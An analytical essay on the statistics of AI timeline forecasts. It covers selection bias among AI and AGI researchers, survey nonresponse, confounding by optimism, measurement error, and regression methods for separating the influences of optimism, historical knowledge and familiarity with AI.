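Familiarity may have little effect on forecasts among AI researchers, but the evidence is too weak to establish this, partly because the sample was small. In Zhang and colleagues' Model 3, the standard error for the version of the question people were asked, which split them roughly in half, was 0.195. With the 208 people in the Expert Survey's comparison by time in the field, it would have been about 0.23, if answers varied as much in 2023 as in 2019. That comparison would probably have missed a difference between typical waits of 20 years in one group and 30 in the other. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's wait was nearly twice the other's. The sample for first degrees was larger, which made a difference between regions much easier to detect, so the significant result for Asia and the null result for experience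 don't show that education matters more than experience.

The range of familiarity among experts is also narrow. Everyone in the Expert Survey had recently published at a leading AI venue, and Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. A trait can have a large effect across the whole population and still explain little among people who nearly all have a lot of it. If the correlation between familiarity and forecasts in the population is *r*, and familiarity varies only *u* times as much among experts, the correlation among experts will be roughly

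*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If familiarity with AI and forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 in the population, and experts' familiarity varies 30% as much as everyone else's, the correlation among experts is about 0.09. A survey would need nearly 900 experts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that experts are unusual only in their familiarity. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. For example, people may become experts partly because they already expect fast progress.

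Poor measures of knowledge weaken the results further. Suppose researchers' knowledge of the most capable systems correlates at 0.3 with their forecasts, but their citation counts correlate at only 0.4 with that knowledge. If citations are related to forecasts only through that knowledge, the two will correlate at just 0.12. Better measures would therefore help even without a larger sample.

AI use could also persuade some people that HLMI is near and others that it is far away, leaving the average forecast unchanged. In that case, heavy users' forecasts would be more spread out than light users', and researchers could ask people which experiences with AI had changed their minds. Two heavy users might disagree because one had watched a system finish a week's programming in an hour and the other had watched one fail at simple arithmetic.

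## Who becomes an AI expert, and who answers surveys

If AI researchers forecast earlier dates than other people, they may have learned something from their work, or people who already expected fast progress may have been more likely to enter the field.

### The selection argument

AI Impacts thinks this selection happens when people enter AI, and again when those who think human-level AI is feasible soon choose AGI research over other AI work. AI researchers should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed, and AGI researchers should give even earlier dates.

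A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares surveys of researchers at leading AI companies with a survey of philosophers. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but religious people are probably more likely to choose that specialty, so the survey is weak evidence that studying the arguments leads people to believe in God.

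The selection argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment. If a forecaster follows an explicit procedure that other people can check, her beliefs when she entered the field matter much less. AI Impacts thinks most AI forecasts depend heavily on judgment.

### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts' evidence comes from the collection of public predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had commissioned it. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, and adding some missing predictions, reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts then read each statement as giving a year from which human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. These are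 the medians for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher gave a date 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median for other AI researchers. The gap was about five years between the earliest forecasters in each group and at least 60 years between the latest, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

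These samples are tiny. A colleague of Grace's sorted people into groups quickly, mostly from what he knew about them, and he probably already knew some of their predictions. The recorded years can also be later than people's real expectations. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 will say yes if asked whether it will exist by 2060, and the collection will list their prediction as 2060.

AI Impacts didn't check whether AGI researchers gave earlier dates simply because they made their predictions earlier. A later tally by Armstrong, which Grace published, avoids this problem by counting the years from when each person made the prediction. In that tally, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers'. Only 8% were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% for the other researchers. The gap between the groups is therefore probably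 not due only to when they made their predictions.

The spreadsheet error mentioned earlier undermined Armstrong and Sotala's original finding that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. That finding would have counted against the selection argument. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Grace found five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, in both the expert and non-expert groups.

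### How large the bias could be

AI Impacts claims that most of the selection bias is in the smaller group, the people who enter the field, and that the bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people think HLMI is 20 years away and half think it is 60 years away. Suppose also that 8% of those who say 20 years go into AI, compared with 2% of those who say 60, and that nobody changes their forecast after entering.

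| | Say 20 years | Say 60 years | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 40 years |
| Insiders | 40 | 10 | 28 years |
| Outsiders | 460 | 490 | 40.6 years |

Insiders' forecasts are on average 12.6 years earlier than outsiders', even though expertise had no effect on anyone's forecast. The insiders' average is 12 years earlier than the average for everyone, while the outsiders' is only 0.6 years later. AI Impacts' claim about the smaller group is therefore right, since removing 50 people from a population of 1,000 can't change the average of those who remain by much.

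If *a* is the share of the first half who enter and *b* the share of the second half, the insiders' average is

(20*a* + 60*b*)/(*a* + *b*)

The bias depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, not on how large they are. If 4% and 1% entered, the field would be half the size, but its members' forecasts would still average 28 years. If 8% and 4% entered, the average would be about 33 years, and the bias would shrink from 12 years to about 7.

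The gap between insiders' and outsiders' average forecasts doesn't always match the selection bias. Suppose that working in AI teaches people about obstacles, which adds 10 years to every insider's forecast. Insiders then average 38 years, and the gap is only 2.6 years. But if everyone had learned the same things, the average across everyone would be 50 years, so selection still makes the insiders' average 12 years too early. If expertise instead took 10 years off each insider's forecast, the gap would be 22.6 years, but the selection bias would still be 12.

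The 18-year gap is therefore an upper limit on selection bias among AGI researchers only if nothing else makes insiders' forecasts later. AI Impacts sees few reasons to expect such an effect, but also says that "expertise could go either way". In the 2016 Expert Survey, experienced researchers' estimates of past progress implied much later dates than newcomers' estimates did, so expertise might make forecasts later. If it does, the selection bias could be larger than 18 years.

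AI Impacts also suggests a gap of several decades between AI researchers and everyone else, but this is based on only six people, and larger surveys don't clearly support it. AI Impacts mentions a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in which computer scientists and other academics had fairly similar views. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which outsiders gave *earlier* dates than experts. The median years for HLMI were 2065 and 2061 in two groups of AI and robotics experts, but 2039 among 548 people who had read an online article about a poker-playing AI. Those readers had chosen to read about AI, so they weren't typical outsiders.

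### Did the people who entered know more?

People who expected fast progress may have had good reasons. In the example, those who said 20 years might have followed AI research more closely than those who said 60. The field would then have attracted better-informed people, and adding 12 years to its average forecast to correct for selection would discard useful information. The 12-year difference is the same either way, but it is a bias only under AI Impacts' assumption that people's early expectations have little to do with knowledge.

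Grace considers three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and tries to tell them apart by the pattern of dates each would produce:

- **Overconfidence about their own project:** AGI researchers' dates would look like other AI researchers' dates with every wait shortened by the same proportion.
- **Selection:** AGI researchers would resemble the AI researchers with the earliest dates.
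- **Better information:** AGI researchers' dates might fall in a narrower range, or avoid years that informed people can rule out.

All three patterns look similar on a graph and roughly fit the data. Grace reasonably finds it hard to imagine that selection has no effect, but we can't infer the size of the effect from that.

Another approach is to check whether people with early dates have made better predictions about things whose outcomes are now known. In the exercise on AI progress in 2025 mentioned earlier, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that people with early dates have better information. But two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what will follow from them, so one of them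 could still know more about the long run.

### Forecasts at three AI conferences

Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected better data on how AGI researchers differ from the rest of the field. In summer 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, which cover AI in general, and at a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI), which included the annual AGI conference. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from HLAI.

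Respondents estimated how many years would pass before AI could do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. Some questions were about many specialised systems working collectively, and others were about a single broadly capable system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used regression to compare the conferences, holding job, region and gender constant. The last column converts their coefficients into percentages, assuming they used natural logarithms.

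| Milestone | Median wait, all respondents | Wait predicted at HLAI, compared with the other conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, specialised systems | 10 years | 31% shorter |
| 90% of tasks, specialised systems | 25 years | 49% shorter |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 years | 50% shorter |
| 99% of tasks, specialised systems | 50 years | 46% shorter |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 years | 54% shorter |

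All these differences were statistically significant except the first (*p* = 0.061). People at HLAI expected to wait about half as long for most of the milestones. This agrees with the MIRI data, which came from a smaller sample. Respondents' jobs made no significant difference to these dates.

HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as other respondents, in proportion to how long they expected to wait for a broad system that does 99% of tasks. Their wait was 54% shorter, and the range between their 10% and 90% dates was 53% narrower. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from the narrower range that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, but halving every expected wait also halves the range.

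Very confident people might have chosen the HLAI conference and also given early dates. To check for something like this, Gruetzemacher and colleagues identified 41 people who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one question about near-term events. Accounting for them hardly changed the difference between conferences. But the researchers had no record of what people expected before choosing a conference, so they can't tell whether the difference came from selection, better information, or what people learned at HLAI.

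Conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variance in the dates. Even if selection caused the whole gap between conferences, most of the disagreement would still be among people who had chosen the same conference. The analysis also left out anyone who said a milestone would take more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never". Fifteen people gave such an answer for at least one milestone. If most of them were at ICML or IJCAI, the true gap was larger.

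### Which predictions reach the public

Predictions in books and articles go through another kind of selection. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and that publishers prefer alarming claims. People also like to state unusual views, though this should favor very late predictions as well as very early ones.

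The way researchers collect predictions can add to the problem. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later may have no reason to. A researcher who reads all ten books will find only early dates.

The original MIRI collection contained a similar error. Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection recorded Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's opposing one. It also contained several predictions of 70 years, which seem to have come from a question with three possible answers: within 70 years, much later, or never. The collection left out everyone who gave the second or third answer, so the question practically determined the 70-year figure.

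Surveys should suffer less from these problems, because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date 2 years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at less than a decade. The real difference may be larger, because someone who makes a statement about 2060 may expect AI well before then.

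The oldest predictions show how far public statements can differ from opinion in the field. All six pre-1980 predictions in the collection put human-level AI less than 30 years away, but 42% of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey thought it would take more than 50 years.

Publication probably doesn't explain the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, though. In one set of interviews that AI Impacts counted as a survey, the median was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers. This gap makes collections of predictions hard to interpret, since their average depends on how many people from each group they include. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were aimed specifically at AGI researchers.

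### Who answers the Expert Survey

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in the Expert Survey. If those who expected HLMI soon were more likely to respond, the sample would have been skewed toward early dates a second time. Suppose 20% of the insiders who say 20 years respond, and 10% of those who say 60 do. Of the 50 insiders in the example, 8 from the first group and 1 from the second would respond. Their average forecast would be about 24 years, compared with 28 for all insiders and 40 for everyone.

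Grace and colleagues tried to prevent bias in who answered their survey. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after payment raised the response rate in a pilot, and they sent at least four reminders. They revealed little about the questions in the invitation, but they linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could still find out what the survey was about.

They also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no significant relationship with answers about HLMI.

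The shortage of respondents from Asia could matter, because researchers with first degrees from Asia gave dates about 11 years earlier than the others. They made up 39% of the respondents in that comparison. If people with Asian degrees responded at the same rate as people living in Asia, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would move the average forecast earlier by less than a year.

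None of these checks can detect the bias in the example. Two researchers of the same age, sex, region and citation count could have very different views about HLMI, and only the one who expects it soon might reply. Grace and colleagues argue that enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, because only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But enthusiasts could still have been heavily over-represented, for example if the figure for non-respondents, which nobody knows, was 2%.

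Skipped questions are a much smaller problem. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most skipped question, about when AI researchers' own jobs would become automatable.

Selection can also affect comparisons among the people who answered. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were less hopeful as well as more worried. Of this group, 41% gave extremely good outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say that this too may be a selection effect. As with extremely bad outcomes, though, another of their tables shows the opposite pattern, with a median probability for extremely good outcomes of 15% among people who had thought more and 10% among those who had thought less.

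### Have experts' dates been too early?

AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates are probably decades too early. Since then, their dates for HLMI in the Expert Survey have moved even earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

Experts also seem to have underestimated some recent progress. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, METR, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the median expert expected by December had occurred within three weeks.

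Not all forecasts have moved earlier. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later. Some of these shifts are unavoidable, since a task that people expected by 2020 has to get a later date if AI still can't do it in 2022.

Experts' recent caution doesn't rule out a selection effect, because the selection argument compares experts with equally well-informed people who didn't choose the field, and both groups could be too cautious. If HLMI in the example arrived after 15 years, the insiders' average of 28 years would be 13 years too late, but selection would have brought it 12 years closer to the truth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the median member of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert. This gap could reflect selection, but experts could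 also have given the earlier date because they know more.

New researchers entering the field may explain part of the change in AI researchers' forecasts. If many people joined AI after 2016 because they expected rapid progress, the average forecast would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. New entrants are less likely to explain why the forecast moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, which were only 14 months apart.

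Nobody can yet check forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. Experts could underestimate benchmark scores over a year and still expect HLMI too early, for example because the last few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest. If HLMI arrives, we will learn whose dates were closest, but not why. Someone who gave the right year might have known more than other people, or might have expected fast progress before learning anything about AI.

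## Separating the influences in survey data

Regression can help separate the effects of general optimism, historical knowledge and familiarity with AI, but only if a survey measures all three. None of the surveys described so far did, so most of the effect sizes below are illustrative values chosen to show how much each statistical problem could matter.

### The basic model

The simplest version of the three-factor hypothesis is

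log(*years*) = *a* + *b*₁*O* + *b*₂*H* + *b*₃*F* + error

Here *years* is the number of years after which a person gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing, and log is the natural logarithm. *O*, *H* and *F* are the person's scores for general optimism, historical knowledge and familiarity with AI. Researchers standardise each score so that 0 is the sample average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The error covers everything else that affects the forecast, such as whether the person thinks present methods will be enough to build HLMI.

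Taking the log of the forecast wait keeps a few answers of thousands of years from dominating the results. It also means that a trait changes the wait by a percentage rather than a fixed number of years, as in Zhang and colleagues' regressions. This seems realistic, since an experience that takes 5 years off a 50-year forecast probably won't take 5 years off a 6-year one.

For example, if *b*₃ is −0.10, someone one standard deviation above average in familiarity expects a wait 9.5% shorter than the average person does. If the average person expects to wait 25 years, this person expects to wait 22.6 years.

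UCLA's *How do I interpret a regression model* explains that the coefficient is a change in the expected *log* of the outcome. *How to improve the substantive interpretation of regression results* warns that exponentiating an expected log doesn't give the expected number of years. For example, if one person says 10 years and another says 40, their average is 25, but exponentiating the average of their logs gives 20. The 25 years given for the "average person" in the earlier illustration is therefore a typical wait, close to the median, and the mean would be higher.

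To judge whether an effect is large, we also need to know how much forecasts vary. In the 2023 Expert Survey, the middle 70% of answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50. If the logs of the answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.95. The illustrations below round this to 1.

If a survey asks for the probability of HLMI by a fixed date, the same model can be used with that probability as the outcome. The coefficients are then in percentage points, and the problems below still apply.

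### Confounding

Suppose the true effects are −0.20 for optimism and −0.10 for familiarity. Suppose also that optimism and familiarity have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because optimistic people are quicker to try new tools, and that historical knowledge is unrelated to both. A researcher who measured only familiarity would overestimate the size of its effect.

With one predictor, the regression slope is the covariance of the predictor with the outcome, divided by the predictor's variance. Williams (2015), in *Specification Error*, starts from this formula to ask what happens when a researcher mistakenly leaves out another predictor. Familiarity has a variance of 1 because it is standardised, so its slope is its covariance with everything on the right-hand side of the model:

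*b*₃ + 0.4 × *b*₁ + 0 × *b*₂ = −0.10 − 0.08 = −0.18

Nearly half of the apparent effect of familiarity comes from optimism. If someone of average familiarity expects to wait 25 years, the researcher would report that someone one standard deviation above average expects to wait 20.9 years, but familiarity alone would shorten the expected wait only to 22.6 years.

Leaving out historical knowledge doesn't cause bias here. Wabash College's *Introductory Econometrics* explains that omitting a variable causes no bias if it is uncorrelated with the predictors in the model. Researchers can't assume that historical knowledge is uncorrelated with them in a real survey, because people who study AI probably learn some of its history.

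Bias of this size is common in real data. In lecture slides, Cunningham predicts the prestige of occupations from income and gets a slope of 1.080. When he adds education, which has a 0.73 correlation with income, the slope for income falls to 0.599.

Confounding can also hide an effect. If optimism made people's dates *later*, with a coefficient of +0.25, it would add 0.10 to the estimated slope for familiarity and exactly cancel the true effect of −0.10. The researcher would find no link between familiarity and forecasts, even though familiarity shortened everyone's expected wait. The weak results for familiarity among AI researchers could have a similar cause, since none of those studies measured general optimism.

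### Controlling for optimism with an imperfect scale

Adding a measure of optimism to the model only partly controls for optimism, because questionnaires measure it with some error.

A scale's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the optimism scale has reliability *λ*, and *r* is the true correlation between optimism and familiarity, the estimated effect of familiarity is

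*b*₃ + *b*₁*r* × (1 − *λ*)/(1 − *λr*²)

With a perfectly reliable scale, the second term disappears and the estimate is −0.10. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimate is about −0.135, so the scale removes just over half of the bias. A reliability of 0.6 is within the range of 0.57 to 0.75 that Hinz and colleagues found for the standard optimism test.

The error also weakens the apparent effect of optimism, from −0.20 to about −0.14 for each standard deviation of the scale. The two factors now look about equally important, although optimism has twice the effect. Researchers will tend to attribute the influence of the factor they measure less well to the one they measure better.

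Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with an example in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, so the two rise together. Controlling for the recorded temperature makes the link disappear. But when Westfall and Yarkoni simulated 120 days of data and controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, ice cream sales still "predicted" deaths in 92% of simulations.

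A bigger sample makes the mistake more likely, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. In the optimism illustration, suppose that familiarity has no effect. A regression that controls for the 0.6-reliability scale would still find a statistically significant effect of familiarity about 10% of the time with 400 people and about 46% with 3,000.

If familiarity is measured without error, a better optimism scale always removes more of the bias. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this result comes from assuming that both predictors are equally unreliable. False positives are less common when both measures are terrible because the survey can then hardly detect anything, true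 or false.

### Correcting for the error

Latent-variable models, also called structural equation models, account for measurement error in survey answers. They treat a person's answers to several statements as noisy signs of one underlying trait and estimate the noise from how closely the answers agree.

The idea is easiest to see with correlations. In the illustration, the imperfect scale has a correlation of 0.31 with familiarity and −0.186 with the log of the wait. Dividing each by the square root of 0.6 gives the correlations for optimism itself, 0.40 and −0.24. Familiarity's own correlation with the log of the wait is −0.18, so its corrected effect is

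(−0.18 + 0.40 × 0.24)/(1 − 0.40²) = −0.10

which is the true value. If the researcher had wrongly assumed a reliability of 0.8, the answer would have been about −0.12.

Many surveys have only one question about knowledge of AI, so researchers cannot estimate how reliable that measure is. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. If the effect remains at every plausible value, the conclusion is fairly safe.

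They also apply the correction to real data from about 600 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires, both measuring extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. The two versions of a trait often seemed to make separate contributions to people's behaviour in ordinary regressions, but almost never did in latent-variable models. Research on AI forecasts could easily run into the same problem. If scores for general optimism and outcome optimism both predict the dates people give, they may be separate influences or two noisy measures of much the same thing.

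### When one factor changes the effect of another

The basic model assumes that familiarity has the same percentage effect on everybody. But someone who has read about AI's past disappointments may be less impressed by a clever chatbot than someone who hasn't. An interaction term allows for this:

log(*years*) = *a* + *b*₁*O* + *b*₂*H* + *b*₃*F* + *b*₄(*F* × *H*) + error

The effect of familiarity is now *b*₃ + *b*₄*H*, so it depends on the person's historical knowledge. Suppose *b*₃ is −0.10 and *b*₄ is 0.05. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity then shortens the wait by 14% among people whose historical knowledge is one standard deviation below average, and by 5% among people one standard deviation above.

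Whether one factor appears to change the effect of another can depend on whether the model measures the forecast wait in years or in logs. If familiarity shortens everyone's wait by 10%, it takes 2 years off a 20-year forecast and 6 off a 60-year one. If people who know more history also give later dates, familiarity would seem to have a larger effect on them in a model that used years, but the log model would show no interaction. Researchers should therefore say which scale they are using when they claim that one factor changes the effect of another.

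The most important interaction to test for optimism is probably with whether a person welcomes advanced AI. Without that term, the basic model could show little effect of optimism because opposite effects among people who do and don't welcome it cancel out.

### When one factor works through another

Optimism might also affect forecasts by leading people to learn about AI, which would make familiarity a mediator (a step between a cause and its effect). If each standard deviation of optimism raises familiarity by 0.4 standard deviations, optimism has a direct effect of −0.20 and an indirect effect of 0.4 × −0.10 = −0.04, for a total of −0.24.

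A model that includes familiarity estimates the direct effect of optimism on forecast dates, −0.20. A model without familiarity estimates the total effect, −0.24, which includes any effect optimism has through familiarity. Both estimates are correct, but the model without familiarity is the right one for measuring how much earlier optimists' dates are because of their optimism.

Causation could also run the other way, with AI use making people more optimistic. The total effect of familiarity would then be −0.18, and controlling for optimism would wrongly remove almost half of it. This is more plausible for outcome optimism, which a few weeks with a good AI system might well change, than for general optimism, which is fairly stable.

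No statistical test on these data can distinguish whether optimism affects familiarity or familiarity affects optimism. Zoh and colleagues note that a confounder, a mediator and a predictor that is only correlated with another can all produce the same set of correlations. Researchers have to decide which factor comes first from other evidence or from what is plausible. They can also report the results under both assumptions, which here are −0.10 if optimism comes first and −0.18 if familiarity does.

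Including pace expectation in the model is an especially tempting mistake, because the variable predicts forecasts well and would make the model look much more successful. Familiarity and historical knowledge probably affect a person's date largely by changing how fast they expect technology to advance, so most of their effects would disappear among people with the same pace expectation.

Controlling for a mediator can also create a false pattern. Suppose that working in software makes people more familiar with AI and also leads them to give earlier dates for other reasons, such as what they hear from colleagues. If an optimist and a pessimist are equally familiar with AI, the pessimist is more likely to work in software, because something other than temperament must have made her familiar with it. Her job leads her to give an earlier date, so optimism looks less important than it is. Including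 occupation in the model would solve this problem, but only if the survey asked about it.

### Why studying only experts can mislead

The sample in a survey of AI experts has the same problem. Suppose that in the population, optimism is unrelated to how familiar people were with AI before choosing a career, but both traits make people more likely to enter AI. Each row in this illustration starts with 1,000 people.

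| | Share who enter AI | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither optimistic nor familiar | 1% | 10 |
| Optimistic only | 5% | 50 |
| Familiar only | 5% | 50 |
| Both | 9% | 90 |

In the population, half of the people familiar with AI are optimists, as are half of those unfamiliar with it. Among those who entered the field, 64% of the familiar people are optimists (90 of 140), compared with 83% of the unfamiliar (50 of 60). Most people who entered knowing little about AI must have had some other reason to join, which here was optimism.

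Now suppose that optimists expect waits a third shorter than other people do, and that early familiarity has no effect on forecasts. In a survey of experts, those who had been familiar with AI beforehand would give waits about 8% longer than the other experts. This difference would be accurate for the experts surveyed, but it would not measure the effect of familiarity on forecasts.

A good measure of optimism would remove this bias by letting researchers compare optimists with optimists. But it wouldn't help if people also entered the field because of their forecasts, as in the earlier example of insiders and outsiders. Choosing a sample partly by its members' answers distorts the coefficients even when the model includes every relevant trait, and usually makes them too small. For this reason, a survey of the general public is better for estimating the three effects, even if researchers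 mainly want to understand experts.

### Sharing out the explained variance

The amount of disagreement each factor explains has no single value when the factors are correlated, because they explain some of the same disagreement.

In the illustration, optimism and familiarity together explain 6.6% of the variance in the logs of people's waits. Researchers could add optimism to the model first and then see how much familiarity adds, or start with familiarity:

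| | Credited to optimism | Credited to familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism enters first | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Familiarity enters first | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Average | 4.6% | 2.0% |

Familiarity's share is four times as large when it goes first. A common solution is to average over every possible order. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the method to a 1980 textbook and explain that it is the same as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. With *p* predictors, the share of predictor *i* is

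Σ [*s*!(*p* − *s* − 1)!/*p*!] × [*R*²(*S* with *i*) − *R*²(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other predictors, *s* is the number of predictors in *S*, and *R*² is the proportion of variance that a model explains. Three predictors require 8 regressions, counting the one with no predictors, and ten require 1,024. If historical knowledge had an effect of 0.10 or −0.10, it would account for 1% of the variance regardless of the order in which the predictors were added, because it is unrelated to the other two factors.

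With two predictors, the method gives each the part that only it can explain, plus half of the part they share. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes this as an equitable distribution. Here the shared part is 2.4%, so each predictor gets 1.2% of it. Equal division is a reasonable convention, but the data don't show that half is the right amount.

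These shares aren't causal effects. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, notes that a predictor with a coefficient of zero can still get a share if it is correlated with one that matters. In the illustration, familiarity would still get about 8% of the explained variance if its coefficient were zero, because it is correlated with optimism. Coleman considers this useful for explanation, since a variable with no direct effect may act through another one. But familiarity would get the same 8% if it were only a by-product of optimism and influenced nothing.

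A share also has no sign, so it can't show whether familiarity makes forecasts earlier or later. Like a correlation, it depends on how much familiarity varies in the sample.

In a sample of a few hundred people, the shares are uncertain too. Coleman recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing respondents to see how much the shares change. Without some measure of uncertainty, a ranking of the three factors could easily be due to chance.

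### Using answers that don't give a date

The basic model requires every respondent to give a number of years. Interval models can use answers that give limits instead of a single number. They are related to the survival models that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose the logs of people's waits follow a bell curve centred on the value the model predicts. For someone with average traits, the centre is log(25) and the standard deviation is about 1. The chance that she would tick "more than 20 years" is the area under the curve above log(20), which is 59%. If her familiarity were one standard deviation higher, the chance would be 55%. The computer calculates the chance of each person's actual answer in this way, whether a number, a range or a limit, and searches for the coefficients that make the whole set of answers most likely. A respondent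 who says that HLMI is already here can count as having a wait below some very short limit, such as a year.

If a researcher recorded every answer of "more than 20 years" as exactly 20, the apparent effect of familiarity would shrink from −0.10 to about −0.04, because most people's recorded answers could no longer change.

"Never" needs different treatment, because a person who thinks machines will never do every job isn't just expecting a very long wait. A two-part model has one equation for *whether* people expect the milestone and another for *when*. If *p* is the chance that a person says it will happen at some point, the "whether" equation is

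log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *c* + *d*₁*O* + *d*₂*H* + *d*₃*F*

The "when" equation is the basic model, fitted to those who said yes. The Swedish survey's questions already suit such a model.

Separate equations are useful because a trait may affect the two answers differently. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, people who rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, the group that mostly expected AI to change little. But among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge higher gave slightly later dates. Knowledge might make people more confident that AI will change things but less confident that superintelligence will come soon.

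Another possible explanation, relevant to any two-part model, is that the group of people who expect superintelligence has changed. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people who know little about AI expect superintelligence, on average in 15 years, and the rest say "never". Learning about AI changes none of the 40 people's dates, but it persuades 20 of the others that superintelligence will come in 40 years. The average wait among people who expect it rises from 15 years to about 23, even though nobody has moved to a later date and more people now expect it.

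For this reason, researchers shouldn't interpret the "when" equation alone. They can combine the two equations to calculate the chance that a person expects the milestone by a given year, which more accurately reflects the effect of learning about AI. In the example, the share of people who expect superintelligence within 50 years rises from 40% to 60%.

### Measuring pace expectation with several dates

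One date is a noisy measure of how fast a person expects AI to advance. If people's dates for several milestones tend to be early or late together, a factor model can separate what the dates have in common from what is peculiar to each:

date for milestone *j* = average for *j* + *l*ⱼ × pace expectation + error

The loading *l*ⱼ is how strongly pace expectation affects the date for milestone *j*. In the Swedish survey, the 15 correlations between people's dates for the six scenarios ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 and averaged 0.50. If a single common factor produced all these correlations, and every scenario reflected it equally, the factor would account for half the variance in each date. The average of the six dates would then have a reliability of about 0.86 as a measure of pace expectation, compared with 0.50 for one date.

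A study with a more reliable measure needs fewer people. If a trait had a true correlation of 0.14 with pace expectation, a study that used one date would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, while one that averaged six dates would need about 470.

However, the common factor might partly reflect a habit of ticking the same period every time. If the survey also asked for dates unrelated to AI, such as when people will land on Mars, researchers could fit one factor for all the dates and another for the AI dates only. Answering habits and general expectations of technology would then have less effect on the AI factor.

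Before averaging each respondent's dates, analysts should also check that the dates are correlated in the group they're studying. They were correlated among Swedish adults, but not among the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed. Averaging those researchers' dates would therefore mix separate opinions instead of measuring one expectation more accurately.

### How many people a study needs

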